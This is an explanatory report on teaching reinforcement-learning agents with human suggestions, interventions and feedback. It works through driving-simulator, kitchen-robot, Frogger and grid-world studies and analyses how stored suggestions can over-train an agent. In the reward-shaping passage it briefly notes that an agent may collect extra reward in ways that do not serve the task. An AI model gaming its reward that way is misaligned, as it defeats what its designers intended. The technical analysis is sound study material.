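# Learning from human suggestions during reinforcement learning: interactive advice, trainer interfaces and the risk of over-training

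## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. The method has produced strong players of backgammon, Go and video games, but it can be slow because an agent that starts with no knowledge of the task must try many bad actions before it finds good ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a person, the trainer, help while the agent is still learning. One way is to give suggestions, also called action advice, which are messages that name an action the agent should take or should have taken. The effect of a suggestion depends on how the agent learns and on the point at which the suggestion enters the learning process.

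### A car at a junction

In *Parallelized Interactive Machine Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Hickey (2018) trained a simulated car that could go forward, left or right. The state is the agent's information about its situation, in this case the picture from a front camera. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In this study, the reward depended on the car's speed and its position and angle on the street, with a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the road. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

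A good policy takes later rewards into account as well as the next one. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), distinguishes reward, which measures what is good immediately, from value, which measures what is good in the long run. A slow turn may earn little reward itself but lead to a long clear street. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the agent multiplies each one by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards.

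The agent has to learn these Q-values from experience. The most common method in this report is Q-learning, whose update Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

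Suppose the Q-values at the junction are 4 for forward, 2 for left and 1 for right. The car turns left, earns a reward of 1 and enters a side street where the highest Q-value is 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. This is 8 above the old estimate for left, and adding half of that gap raises the estimate from 2 to 6. Left now has a higher Q-value than forward, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will turn left at the junction instead of driving straight on.

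### Exploration, bootstrapping and replay memory

In that example, the agent began with a left turn that it had not estimated to be the best action. Agents make such moves on purpose, which is called exploration. The usual rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 5% and the random choice falls evenly on three actions, the car turns left about once in sixty visits to the junction. A route that needs three such choices in a row would occur about once in 216,000 attempts. Chen and Hickey's agent started with entirely random driving and reduced the random share to 5% over 5,000 steps. The main attraction of suggestions is that a trainer who knows the way can replace much of this searching with a few key presses.

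The second idea is bootstrapping, in which the agent updates its estimate for one state from its current estimate for the next. The value of 10 for the side street was only an estimate. If the street is really a dead end worth nothing, the correct target was 1, and the Q-value for left should have fallen from 2 to 1.5 instead of rising to 6. The error also spreads backwards. If driving along the road that leads to the junction earns a reward of 1, the target for that road rises from 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, although nothing on the road has changed. Further trips into the side street will correct these errors in time, but until then the overestimate inflates the values of the states and actions that lead to it.

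The update uses the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent goes on to take, so the agent can learn from behaviour that differs from its own policy. This is called off-policy learning, and it means the calculation is the same if a trainer chose the left turn. But Sutton and Barto warn that off-policy learning can become unstable when combined with bootstrapping and function approximation, which replaces the table of Q-values with a formula that generalises across similar states. They call this combination the "deadly triad".

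A car with a camera needs such a formula because the camera hardly ever records exactly the same picture twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the picture as input and gives a Q-value for each action. Changing the estimate for one junction also changes the estimates for junctions that look like it, so both useful and bad advice can spread.

A DQN also has a replay memory, which stores past steps that the program repeatedly samples for its updates. Successive camera pictures are nearly identical, so training on them in order would bias the network towards whatever the car was doing at the time. Drawing at random from a large store mixes old and new situations. The replay memory in Chen and Hickey's program held up to 500,000 records, each with a picture, an action, a reward and a mark for whether the run had ended. Once training was under way, the program drew 32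 records for every four steps of driving, so each record entered about eight updates on average. Any record in the memory, including a false one, continues to affect the Q-values long after the step it describes.

### Where a trainer can enter

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes planned assistance, which arrives at a fixed time, from interactive assistance, which can arrive at any time while the agent operates. An interactive trainer can respond to the agent's mistakes as they happen, but has to keep watching it. The table lists, in order, the points where a person can step in.

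| Point of entry | What the trainer must know | What the agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning: demonstration | How to perform the task | A recording of states and the person's actions in them |
| At the choice of action: suggestion or intervention | The right action, in time for the agent to use it | The name of an action, or control of the action itself |
| After the action: evaluative feedback | Whether the action was good | A yes, a no or a score |
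| In the reward: reward shaping | Which steps count as progress | A higher or lower reward |
| In the replay memory: stored suggestion | The right action for a moment just past | An extra record that it did not produce by acting |

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, usually made before the agent starts learning. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration from advice by whether the person has to carry out the task or only communicate. Demonstrations need unbroken attention over a complete run, whereas suggestions can be sporadic, and some people who could advise a robot are physically unable to guide its arm. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the person must know how to demonstrate the task properly and may become the bottleneck in training. However, demonstrations suit fast tasks, in which the right moment passes before anyone can give an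 instruction.

Suggestions require a different kind of knowledge. The trainer does not have to steer well, but must know that the car should turn left at this junction before it has gone through. In return, a suggestion carries more information than a judgement. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, put the content of a suggestion at log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of possible actions, against one bit for a yes or no. That is three bits for eight actions and about 1.6 for the car's three. "Left" tells the car which action to take, while "no" to going forward still leaves two possibilities.

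An intervention is a suggestion that takes effect at once because the trainer takes over the controls. The trainer can also simply block an action. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) place the person between the agent and its environment, where they can change the actions going out and the states and rewards coming back. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into the lava, the trainer blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person was involved.

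A trainer who blocks actions needs only rough knowledge to rule out disasters, though that knowledge may not be enough to identify the best action. Abel and colleagues consider a trainer whose estimates of the Q-values are never off by more than β. The trainer may underrate the best action by β and overrate another by β, so the best action can look up to 2β worse than the other. If the trainer blocks only the actions that look more than 2β worse than the apparent best, the best action always stays open. By the same reasoning, no open action is more than 4β worse than the best one.

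Evaluative feedback is a judgement on what the agent has just done. The trainer does not need to know the solution, only whether the result looks right. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists this ease as one of the main advantages, and notes that adding feedback to a demonstration may help the agent outperform the demonstrator. The weakness of evaluative feedback is that the trainer cannot approve the right action until the agent happens to try it. Choosing between two outputs, a related form of judgement, is the dominant method for training language models with human feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as a very limited way for people to express themselves.

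Suggestions can still be more reliable than judgements. In the 2020 study, Bignold and colleagues asked twenty students to help an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Ten approved or disapproved of the agent's last action and ten suggested its next, each using two keys and with half a second per step. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. The researchers attribute the difference to delay. The best direction seldom changes, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is usually still correct, but an untrained agent's actions change erratically, so a late judgement is applied to a different action from the one the trainer meant. The comparison does not show that suggesting needs less knowledge, since both groups had heard the solution beforehand. The amount of information in each response does not explain the difference either, because a choice between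 left and right carries one bit, the same as a yes or no.

Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The extra reward may come from a formula written in advance or from a trainer's live judgements. In the valley experiment, a "yes" added 1 to the reward and a "no" subtracted 1. Bignold and colleagues describe in their framework a bicycle simulation in which the agent originally earned a reward only for reaching its goal. The agent learned faster when the designers added a reward for riding towards the goal. However, an agent may collect the extra reward in ways that do not serve the task. Designers can avoid this by basing the extra reward on the difference between scores given to successive states.

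### Suggestions that the agent carries out and suggestions that it only stores

A Q-learning update needs a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. A suggestion such as "turn left" supplies only the action, so the update still lacks the reward for turning left and the state that comes next.

If the agent carries out the suggestion, the car turns, the simulator returns the missing information (a reward and a new picture), and the agent updates its estimates as it would after any other action. In the simplest version, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, the advice changes what the agent does but does not directly change its internal estimates, so the agent learns only from the effects of following it. A bad suggestion then leads to one bad step, and the poor reward counts against the action. However, following the suggestion tests it on only one reward and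 one new state, and the value of everything beyond that state is still an estimate. If the agent has never visited the side street, a single turn into it reveals little about where it leads.

If the agent only stores a suggestion without acting on it, the environment doesn't test whether the suggestion is good. In Chen and Hickey's system, the trainer's key press put the latest camera frame back into the replay memory with an elevated reward, which the designer had chosen. Suppose a trainer at the junction wrongly suggests right, and the program stores the suggestion with a reward of 10 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no next state. The Q-value for right starts at 1. The first draw from memory raises it to 5.5 and the second to 7.75, which is higher than the 6 for left, even though the car has never turned right.

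Suppose the agent now turns right, hits a fence and receives −10. With a small learning rate and records drawn with equal probability, the Q-value for turning right settles near the average of the records. One suggestion and one crash average 0, so the agent goes back to turning left. Five suggestions and one crash average about 6.7, so it drives at the fence again. A second crash lowers the average to about 4.3, and the agent eventually recovers if the trainer has stopped pressing the key, but not if further suggestions arrive faster than crashes. This is the risk Chen and Hickey describe when they write that a trainer might "over-train" the agent. Even correct suggestions can distort the estimates. If the left turn really earns 1 but the stored record gives it 10, bootstrapping also raises the estimates for every street that leads to the junction.

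An agent may carry out a suggestion and also keep it for later use, or extend it to similar states. In the valley experiment by Bignold and colleagues, wrong advice had no lasting effect because it applied to a single step. They point out that it becomes a major problem once an agent retains advice and generalises from it. One remedy they describe is to reduce the influence of old advice over time, so that the agent relies more and more on its own policy.

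The systems in the following sections differ in how soon the agent tests a suggestion against an actual result and in how much the suggestion influences the agent before then. Comparing these systems lets us ask when suggestions help an agent learn and when many suggestions leave it worse off than if it had learned alone.

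## Suggestion buttons in a driving simulator

Chen and Hickey's Interactive Deep Q-Network (IDQN) is an ordinary DQN, except that while the simulated car is learning, a trainer can press a key to add an extra record to its replay memory. They wanted this mainly because reward functions are tedious to write. A designer who wants the car to learn something new normally has to change the reward, and they hoped that a person could get the same result by telling the car what to do. They also wanted future car owners, who might have no technical skill, to be able to teach a car their preferences or help it in an unfamiliar area.

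### From a key press to a change in steering

The car drove around a residential neighbourhood in AirSim, Microsoft's open-source simulator for autonomous vehicles. The program reduced each picture from the front camera to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. It could steer forward (0), left (−0.25) or right (0.25), but it could not brake because the acceleration setting stayed at 0.35. The reward combined speed, position and angle. An episode, meaning one drive, ended if the car collided with something or left the street.

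The paper does not give the weights of these terms, but the car example in AirSim's documentation gives an idea of the scale. Its reward is between about −1 and 1 for each step on the road and drops to −3 when the car is more than 3.5 units from the centre line. A car on the line gets 0.5 for its position, and a car half a unit to the side gets −0.28. That example has six actions, including braking, and no term for the angle, so Chen and Hickey must have changed it.

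The trainer began a session by starting the simulator and a Python script and pressing the space bar. The car then drove itself. When the trainer saw a mistake, they pressed the up, left or right arrow key or clicked the matching button on the screen. The program then stored the last frame it had processed in the replay memory a second time, with the suggested action and an elevated reward, but the suggestion did not steer the car. The program also left the suggestion out of the history, the short list of recent frames that the network uses to choose its next move.

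From step 200 onwards, the program drew a training batch every four steps, and a suggestion had no effect until it appeared in one. The elevated reward then raised the target for the suggested action in that picture. After enough draws, that action could have the highest Q-value, and the car would then choose it on seeing a similar picture. A second copy of the network, refreshed every 1,000 steps, supplied the value of the next state in each update.

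### The left turn

Chen and Hickey compared a DQN that learned alone with one that also received suggestions. With suggestions, the average reward within each episode varied less, the total reward per episode was higher, and episodes lasted more steps. The paper shows these results in a graph and gives no figures in the text.

The clearest difference was at an intersection, where the car that had received suggestions learned to turn left, while the unaided car drove straight into the fence on the far side of the street. The paper attributes the much higher totals in three of the last four episodes to this turn. The increases in reward and steps are largely the same result measured twice, because a car that avoids the fence drives for longer and collects reward as it goes.

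The left turn is better evidence of learning than the tighter spread of rewards. The paper presents the tighter spread as a sign that the agent had settled on a better policy, but a car that hit the same fence in every episode would also have consistent rewards. The trainer cannot have steered the car through the left turn, because the keys did not move it, and random moves are unlikely to have produced a complete turn in three of four episodes. The network had probably learned to prefer left at that intersection, although the paper does not show how it behaved at others.

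A few suggestions are also likely to be useful at an intersection. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes a car in another simulator, CARLA, that learns by imitating human actions. People took over with the keyboard when the car made an error. They needed to do so only at intersections and in turns, because the car already drove well on straight roads. This produced so few examples that the researchers flipped and rotated the camera images to obtain 200,000 frames. In one example, the car was steering at −0.16 and the person corrected it to −0.34, a sharper turn in the same direction. A trainer using Chen and Hickey's three buttons could not have made that correction because their left button stands for a single steering angle.

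The paper does not state the size of the elevated reward, how many people acted as trainers, how many suggestions they gave, or how many times the researchers repeated the training, so it is difficult to judge how far the result would hold elsewhere. Because exploration is random, two cars with the same program can learn at different speeds, and one unaided car's failure at the fence would not show that unaided cars generally fail there. The paper also does not compare suggestions with the method they were supposed to replace, which was rewriting the reward function to favour the turn.

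Another problem is that the paper's abstract and conclusion conflict on pre-training, which means training a network on recorded human driving before reinforcement learning begins. The abstract reports that starting the DQN from such a network significantly improved training time and performance. According to the conclusion, the pre-trained network was never put into the DQN because the simulator was too complex and time ran out. A separate network was trained on more than 1,500 frames from four recordings of human driving, but it took 64 by 64 pixel colour pictures and produced values for throttle, steering and brake. It could not have replaced the Q-network without changes, since the Q-network used larger grey pictures and chose between three directions. The claimed benefit of pre-training the DQN is therefore an expectation and not a result, so pre-training cannot account for the left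 turn.

### Too many suggestions without visible results

Chen and Hickey use the term "over-train" near the end of the paper, in their plans for future work. They want to limit a trainer's ability to give "too many suggestions without seeing the appropriate feedback" in the form of better results. They mention two possible remedies, better instructions and a better order of training on the suggestions, to make the suggestions' effect more transparent. They did not measure over-training, compare cars that received few and many suggestions, or report a car that became worse after receiving too many.

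They also do not explain how the harm would happen. The following explanation is an analysis of their mechanism, and their experiment did not test it.

Part of the problem is the delay between a suggestion and its effect. At step 2,500, 52.5% of the car's moves were still random. If the program stores one record per step, its memory holds about 2,500 records at that point, and a batch of 32 has a 1.3% chance of containing a particular record. The program would first train on a new suggestion about 350 steps later, on average. Even after the network had learned the suggestion, the car would often make a random move instead. A trainer who sees no improvement may reasonably conclude that the car has not learned the suggestion and press the key again.

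Early suggestions also have more time to influence the network. By step 5,000, the program would have drawn a suggestion from step 1,000 about thirteen times and one from step 4,000 less than twice. The trainer gives the first suggestions before seeing any results.

The other part of the problem is that the suggestions compete with the agent's own experience. Suppose that turning right at some junction is truly worth 0.2 and turning left is worth 0.5, ignoring any future reward. The agent has turned right five times and received 0.2 each time. A trainer who wrongly believes that right is the better way then presses the right arrow, and each press stores a record with a reward of 1.0. The paper describes training that minimises the squared difference between the network's estimates and their targets. With squared error, the best single estimate for a set of records is their average, so after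 n suggestions the estimate for turning right tends towards:

(5 × 0.2 + n × 1.0) / (5 + n)

| Suggestions to turn right | Estimate for right | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | Left |
| 1 | 0.33 | Left |
| 3 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.56 | Right |
| 15 | 0.80 | Right |

One mistaken suggestion does little harm here because the estimate for turning right stays well below the 0.5 for turning left. Four make the agent choose the wrong turn. After fifteen, the agent would have to turn right 21 times, receiving 0.2 each time, before the estimate fell below 0.5. The trainer can press a key fifteen times in a few seconds, but the agent has to drive back to the junction for each of those 21 attempts.

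These numbers depend heavily on the elevated reward, which the paper does not report. If the elevated reward is R, suggestions make the agent prefer right once the ratio of suggestions to real attempts exceeds 0.3 / (R − 0.5). With R = 1 this ratio is 0.6, so the trainer needs more than three suggestions for every five attempts. With R = 10 it is about 0.03, and a single suggestion outweighs as many as 31 real attempts. If R is 0.5 or less, no number of suggestions can make the agent prefer right. However, the buttons were meant to promote good actions that the agent had never tried, and a reward this low might fail to do that too. The paper mentions that a standard DQN limits rewards to between −1 and 1, but it does not specify whether this limit applied to suggestions.

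The calculation also shows a limitation of a button that only adds reward. When a trainer presses left because the car is about to drive into a fence, the new record contains no information about driving forward, so the elevated reward has to be high enough to exceed whatever the agent expects from going forward. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for real cars that both gives a higher expected return to the expert's actions and penalises the actions that made the expert intervene.

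### The picture that follows a suggestion

The averaging example ignored future reward, but a Q-learning update normally includes the value of the next state. A suggestion has no next state of its own, and each record in the memory of Chen and Hickey's program has room for only one picture. The program must therefore have found the next picture in some other way.

The answer is probably in the code they built on. They took their DQN from an example supplied with AirSim. According to AirSim's documentation, the example uses most of the classes and methods of an earlier Atari-playing program, which Microsoft published with its neural network library, the Cognitive Toolkit. That program's components have the same names as those in the paper, and it uses the same memory size (500,000) and batch size (32). When it draws a record, it treats the picture in the following record as the next state.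 This works well when the memory contains only the agent's own steps in order, but an inserted suggestion breaks that order.

Suppose that the car drives forward at a junction, the trainer presses left, and the car then finds itself in front of the fence. If the program adds the suggestion in the usual way, the memory looks like this:

| Record | Picture | Action | Reward | Next picture according to the code |
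| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Junction | Forward, carried out | 0.3 | Junction |
| 101 | Junction | Left, suggested | 1.0 | Fence ahead |
| 102 | Fence ahead | Forward, carried out | Crash penalty | None, the run has ended |

Record 101 combines the suggestion to turn left with the result of driving forward, so it contains no information about where a left turn would lead. Although the trainer was right, the update values the left turn as if it led to the fence, and only the elevated reward raises its value. The same mismatch can also favour a bad suggestion. If the trainer wrongly suggests left while the car is driving safely forward, the update values the left turn as if it led to the safe road ahead.

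The suggestion also corrupts the record before it. In record 100 the car drove forward, but the next picture shows the junction again, as if the car had not moved. The target for driving forward therefore includes the highest Q-value at the junction, and the suggestion has raised one of those values. Pressing left can thus raise the Q-value of driving forward too. In practice the effect would be somewhat less exact, because the code gives the network the last four pictures together, so repeating a picture produces a slightly different state from the original.

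Repeated key presses make this worse. If the trainer presses left several times before the next picture arrives, every suggestion except the last has the same junction as its next state. Once left has the highest Q-value there, its target includes its own estimate, so a rise in the estimate also raises the target. Microsoft's program uses a discount factor of 0.99, while Chen and Hickey do not report theirs. Suppose the factor is 0.99, the elevated reward is 1.0, the car never actually tries turning left and nothing of value follows the final suggestion. The estimate then tends towards 1.0 after one press, 2.9 after three and 13.2 after fifteen. In the averaging example it could never exceed 1.0, however many presses there were. The growth would take several thousand steps because the copy of the network that supplies the next value changes only every 1,000 steps, so again the trainer would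 not see the consequence at the time.

The program could avoid some of these errors by marking each suggestion as the end of a run, so that the update for the suggestion used only its reward. Record 100 would still be wrong, because its next state would still be the repeated picture of the junction. Microsoft's code also never draws a record if any of the four before it is marked this way, so each suggestion would exclude up to four of the agent's own steps from training. Chen and Hickey do not say how they marked the suggestions, and they may have changed how the memory finds the next picture, so these problems may not have affected their car. A safer design would store the next picture inside each record and leave it empty for a suggestion that the car had not carried out.

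The same code uses a different measure of error from the one in the paper, which affects the averaging example. Its Huber loss is the same as squared error for differences below 1 but increases only in proportion to larger ones. The table of suggestions above would not change, as all its differences are smaller than 1, but a very high elevated reward would have much less effect. With five real attempts at 0.2 and one suggestion at 10, the average is 1.83, but the Huber loss gives an estimate of only 0.4. A second suggestion at 10 raises the estimate to 0.6, above the action worth 0.5. The Huber loss therefore limits the effect of one excessive reward, but a trainer who repeats the same mistake can still mislead the agent.

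### Steering that takes effect at once

A later system in the same simulator avoids the missing picture by carrying out the person's action. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, let experts take over the steering of a car that could choose between 33 angles. The reward and the next picture then belong to the human action. The memory stores that action together with the one the agent would have chosen, and the program combines their Q-values before comparing them with the target:

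Q(combined) = λ Q(s, human action) + (1 − λ) Q(s, agent's action)

The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the human action counts. The researchers tried three fixed weights and a weight that fell from 1 to 0 over 80,000 steps. They trained the car in a residential area and then tested it on a coastal road that was not used in training. An episode ended when the car crashed or the total reward exceeded 1,000.

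| Weight on the human action | Average reward, residential area | Average reward, coastal road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 |
| 1 throughout | 812 | 157 |
| 0.5 throughout | 695 | 82 |
| 0, no human input | 762 | 78 |

The falling weight gave the best results on both roads, though its advantage was much clearer on the coastal road because rewards in the residential area varied widely between episodes. The researchers trained each version with human input only twice because experiments with people are expensive, so the exact order is less certain than it appears in the table.

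With a fixed weight of 0.5, the car did worse in the residential area than with no human input. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the human and the agent. Judging from the formula, a more specific reason may be that the reward during an intervention comes from the human action, but a weight of 0.5 applies half of the correction to the agent's action, which the car did not carry out. This is the same kind of mismatch as in record 101, but here it occurs even though the human action has a real result.

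They also doubled the frequency of interventions while keeping the weight at 1. The usual limit was five interventions, one every 20,000 steps. The car improved faster at first, but not in proportion to the extra human effort. This is the closest either study comes to varying the amount of help, and it showed no harm. It does not settle the question of over-training, because the car carried out every intervention and received a real reward for it. But a trainer pressing Chen and Hickey's buttons could add any number of suggestions without testing them this way.

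Sygkounas and colleagues also built a tool to check whether the interventions had been worthwhile. One network predicts what the next picture and reward would have been if the agent had kept control, and another estimates whether the car would have crashed. The tool repeats the prediction for a few steps and compares the total predicted reward with what the car earned under human control. In one example, the human steering earned 2.22 and the agent's predicted total was 2.04. They report that the tool's results matched the human interventions in 94.2% of cases. The crash predictor's accuracy fell from 93% to 83% on the unfamiliar road. A similar tool could in principle estimate the result of a stored suggestion before the agent learned from it, but this one runs only after data collection, so it cannot be used to warn a trainer during a session.

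## Trainer interfaces tested with people

Chen and Hickey describe their arrow keys in detail but say little about how people used them. Other researchers have studied people teaching an agent and found that trainers often use an interface differently than its designers intended. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave an early example in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen.

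### Rewards that players used as suggestions

In the game, a person teaches a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the mixture into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learns by Q-learning. In the first version of the game, the player could influence it only through reward. The player set the reward between −1 and +1 by moving a slider with the mouse, and could attach it to a particular object.

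The program treated every reward as a judgement on the robot's last action. However, 15 of the 18 players also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next, for example by rewarding an empty bowl that was still on the shelf. Suppose the robot has just put down the spoon, and the player rewards the bowl to mean "pick this up". The program treats this suggestion as praise for putting down the spoon and raises the Q-value for that action.

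Thomaz and Breazeal therefore added a second kind of message, called guidance. The player could click on an object to direct the robot's attention to it, and the robot paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to give the player time to click. If the player clicked on the bowl, the robot chose at random among the actions involving it. Without a click, the robot chose as before.

The click changed only what the robot tried. The Q-value update stayed the same, so the robot still learned from the reward that followed. This is a mild form of decision biasing, since the player names an object and leaves the exact action to the robot. Extra clicks also can't build up the way Chen and Hickey's stored suggestions can, because guiding the robot to the bowl ten times makes it handle the bowl ten times, with a real result each time.

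In a second study, Thomaz and Breazeal compared 11 players who had the guidance click with 17 who did not.

| Average per player | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| States visited | 124.4 | 62.7 | 50% |

A trial lasted about 29 actions without guidance and 25 with it, so most of the saving in actions came from needing fewer trials. With guidance, the robot also visited half as many states, which suggests that players kept it away from parts of the kitchen irrelevant to the cake. The saving in players' time was probably smaller, because 368 pauses of 1.5 seconds add up to about nine minutes.

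The groups were small and unequal, so a few unusually slow or quick teachers could have shifted these averages a lot. Thomaz and Breazeal also ran a test in which an expert trained the robot with and without guidance, and guidance helped again. This makes it less likely that the result came only from differences between the two groups of players. But the expert knew how the robot learned, so the test shows how much guidance can help under good conditions, not how much it helps an ordinary player.

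### Judging and suggesting in half a second

The valley experiment by Bignold and colleagues gave trainers much less time, half a second per step, although they could lengthen or shorten this by 25%. The people who suggested a direction were more accurate than those who judged, and they also helped more often, giving advice on more than twice as many steps and using almost twice the share of their opportunities. Each person taught the agent for a single run and stopped when it seemed to have learned or when they were tired of helping.

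Some of these differences are better supported than others. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146 because they had so few participants. One result they count as significant, that people who gave suggestions felt the agent followed their advice better, has exactly that p-value. Under the usual threshold, neither this result nor the difference in the share of opportunities used (p = 0.11) would be significant. The difference in the number of steps (p = 0.037) and the much clearer difference in accuracy would still be significant.

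The researchers also mapped where people made mistakes. Wrong suggestions were concentrated in the middle of the state space, where the best direction changes and a late key press would do the most harm. Wrong judgements occurred almost everywhere, with no clear pattern. This supports their explanation that lateness, more than poor knowledge, made the judgements less accurate.

People's judgements were also mostly positive, averaging 66% approval and ranging from 57% to 100% across individuals. An untrained agent that picks evenly among three actions is right only about a third of the time, so people must have either saved their comments for good moves or approved of many bad ones. The person who approved of everything gave the agent no way to tell a good action from a bad one. Excessive approval can't arise when trainers suggest left or right instead of judging the agent's actions.

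Bignold and colleagues set a low learning rate so that the agent would need help for longer, and they measured the trainers rather than how well the agents learned. Their results therefore give reason to expect better training from suggestions, but they do not show that the agents in this study became better drivers.

### Freezing the game and going back

A trainer who notices a mistake has usually missed the moment at which a suggestion would have prevented it. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, solved this with an interface called Time Warp, which lets the trainer freeze training, step back through up to 50 recent states and take over the controls from the chosen point. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, hopping on logs and turtles, to reach one of five homes. The agent learns from the trainer's actions and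 their real rewards with the ordinary Q-learning update, then continues from the point where the trainer hands back control.

Rewinding also restores the agent's earlier weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its Q-values. If a car hits the frog and the trainer rewinds to a moment before the accident, the agent loses whatever it learned from the accident. It gains experience of a safe crossing but may have to rediscover later that the other route was dangerous.

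Forty-nine college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning, each had ten minutes and up to 5,000 actions to teach an untrained agent. Each student's agent then continued training without help in 30 separate runs, which produced 1,470 agents. Their final average reward was 40.96, compared with 26.38 for agents that had learned alone from the start. Agents taught by three kinds of artificial trainer did about as well, with averages between 41.78 and 44.80. But an artificial trainer needs an agent that has already learned the game, and it has to remain available throughout training.

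The students contributed less than the size of the budget suggests. Using 5,000 actions in ten minutes means taking more than eight per second, faster than most people can make decisions. The program counted "do nothing" as an action whenever a student was in control and pressed no key, so waiting probably used up much of the budget. Burn and colleagues report that most students used up the budget quickly and that, on average, students stopped after 96 episodes. Those who stopped earlier ended with an average reward of 41.89, and those who stopped later with 39.98, a difference that was not statistically significant.

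Burn and colleagues tested every agent at the end of its student's session and called the teacher "good" if the agent's reward was above the average of 11.70, and "bad" if it was not. Surprisingly, after the agents had continued to learn alone, those with bad teachers were ahead, at 42.22 against 39.27 (p = 0.006). The researchers suggest that the bad teachers had led their agents through more of the game, while the good ones had concentrated on collecting reward. They did not measure how much each student explored, so this remains a guess. The 30 agents from each student also shared a starting point, so the evidence is closer to 49 independent cases than to 1,470.

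This finding matters for over-training because Chen and Hickey wanted trainers to wait until results improved before giving more suggestions. In Frogger, better results at the end of the session did not lead to a better agent in the long run, so a trainer who used the current score to judge the teaching could have been misled. Still, the poor teaching did no lasting harm here, since even the agents with bad teachers finished well above the unaided ones. The agents had seen the result of every action they took in the game, and they had thousands of further episodes in which to correct their estimates.

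### Spoken directions that persist

Time Warp requires the trainer to make every move while in control. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) reduces this work by letting one instruction last for several steps. The name comes from an analogy with a push. When the trainer says "right", the agent moves right until "friction" ends the instruction, then chooses for itself again. The designer sets the number of steps by multiplying the instruction's intended duration in seconds by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh recommend starting with a duration between two and eight seconds.

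When the agent follows an instruction, it also stores that instruction for the state it is in. When it returns to that state, it follows the stored instruction again, regardless of its Q-values. A new instruction replaces the old one. Krening and Feigh chose this rule so that people could decide how the agent does a task, even if another way would earn slightly more reward.

The method was tested in Radiation World, a grid on which the agent has to find an injured person and take them to the exit without touching the radiation. With a simulated trainer and instructions that lasted five steps, two words were enough for the agent to go down, then right, and complete the task in 10 steps with a reward of 102 in every episode. Four instructions took it along a safer path further from the radiation, in 12 steps with a reward of 100. A person might reasonably prefer the second path despite its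 slightly lower reward.

Persistence can also spread an instruction to places where it is wrong. Suppose an agent follows each instruction for five steps, and the trainer says "right" when it is three squares from a wall. The agent makes three moves, pushes against the wall for two more steps, and stores "right" for the square beside the wall. In one simulation where the trainer gave advice 20% of the time, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step. Later, the five-step agent earned less reward and took longer because it kept running into walls.

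Krening and Feigh blame the simulated trainer for this, since a person who saw the agent stuck at a wall would quickly say something else. That is plausible as long as the person is still watching, but if the person has left, the agent has no way to correct the mistake. In the example of the wrong turn at a junction, the agent needed 21 real attempts to outweigh fifteen mistaken suggestions. Here, a single mistaken instruction outweighs any number of attempts, because the agent doesn't compare it with experience. On the other hand, repeating an instruction doesn't make it stronger, and one new instruction removes it.

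### What frustrated the trainers

Krening and Feigh also compared their agent with one that learned from spoken praise and criticism. That agent used Policy Shaping, a method that treats a judgement as evidence about which action is right instead of adding it to the reward. The 24 participants were between 18 and 62 years old and included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, according to Krening (2018), an earlier version of the paper. Everyone trained both agents, half starting with each, and stopped when they were satisfied or had had enough. They then rated each agent from 0 to 10.

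The agent that took directions frustrated people less (p = 0.0046), and they rated it more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond and better at the task. It also earned more reward and needed less training time. The number of instructions people gave did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26), so the frustration did not come simply from having to speak more often.

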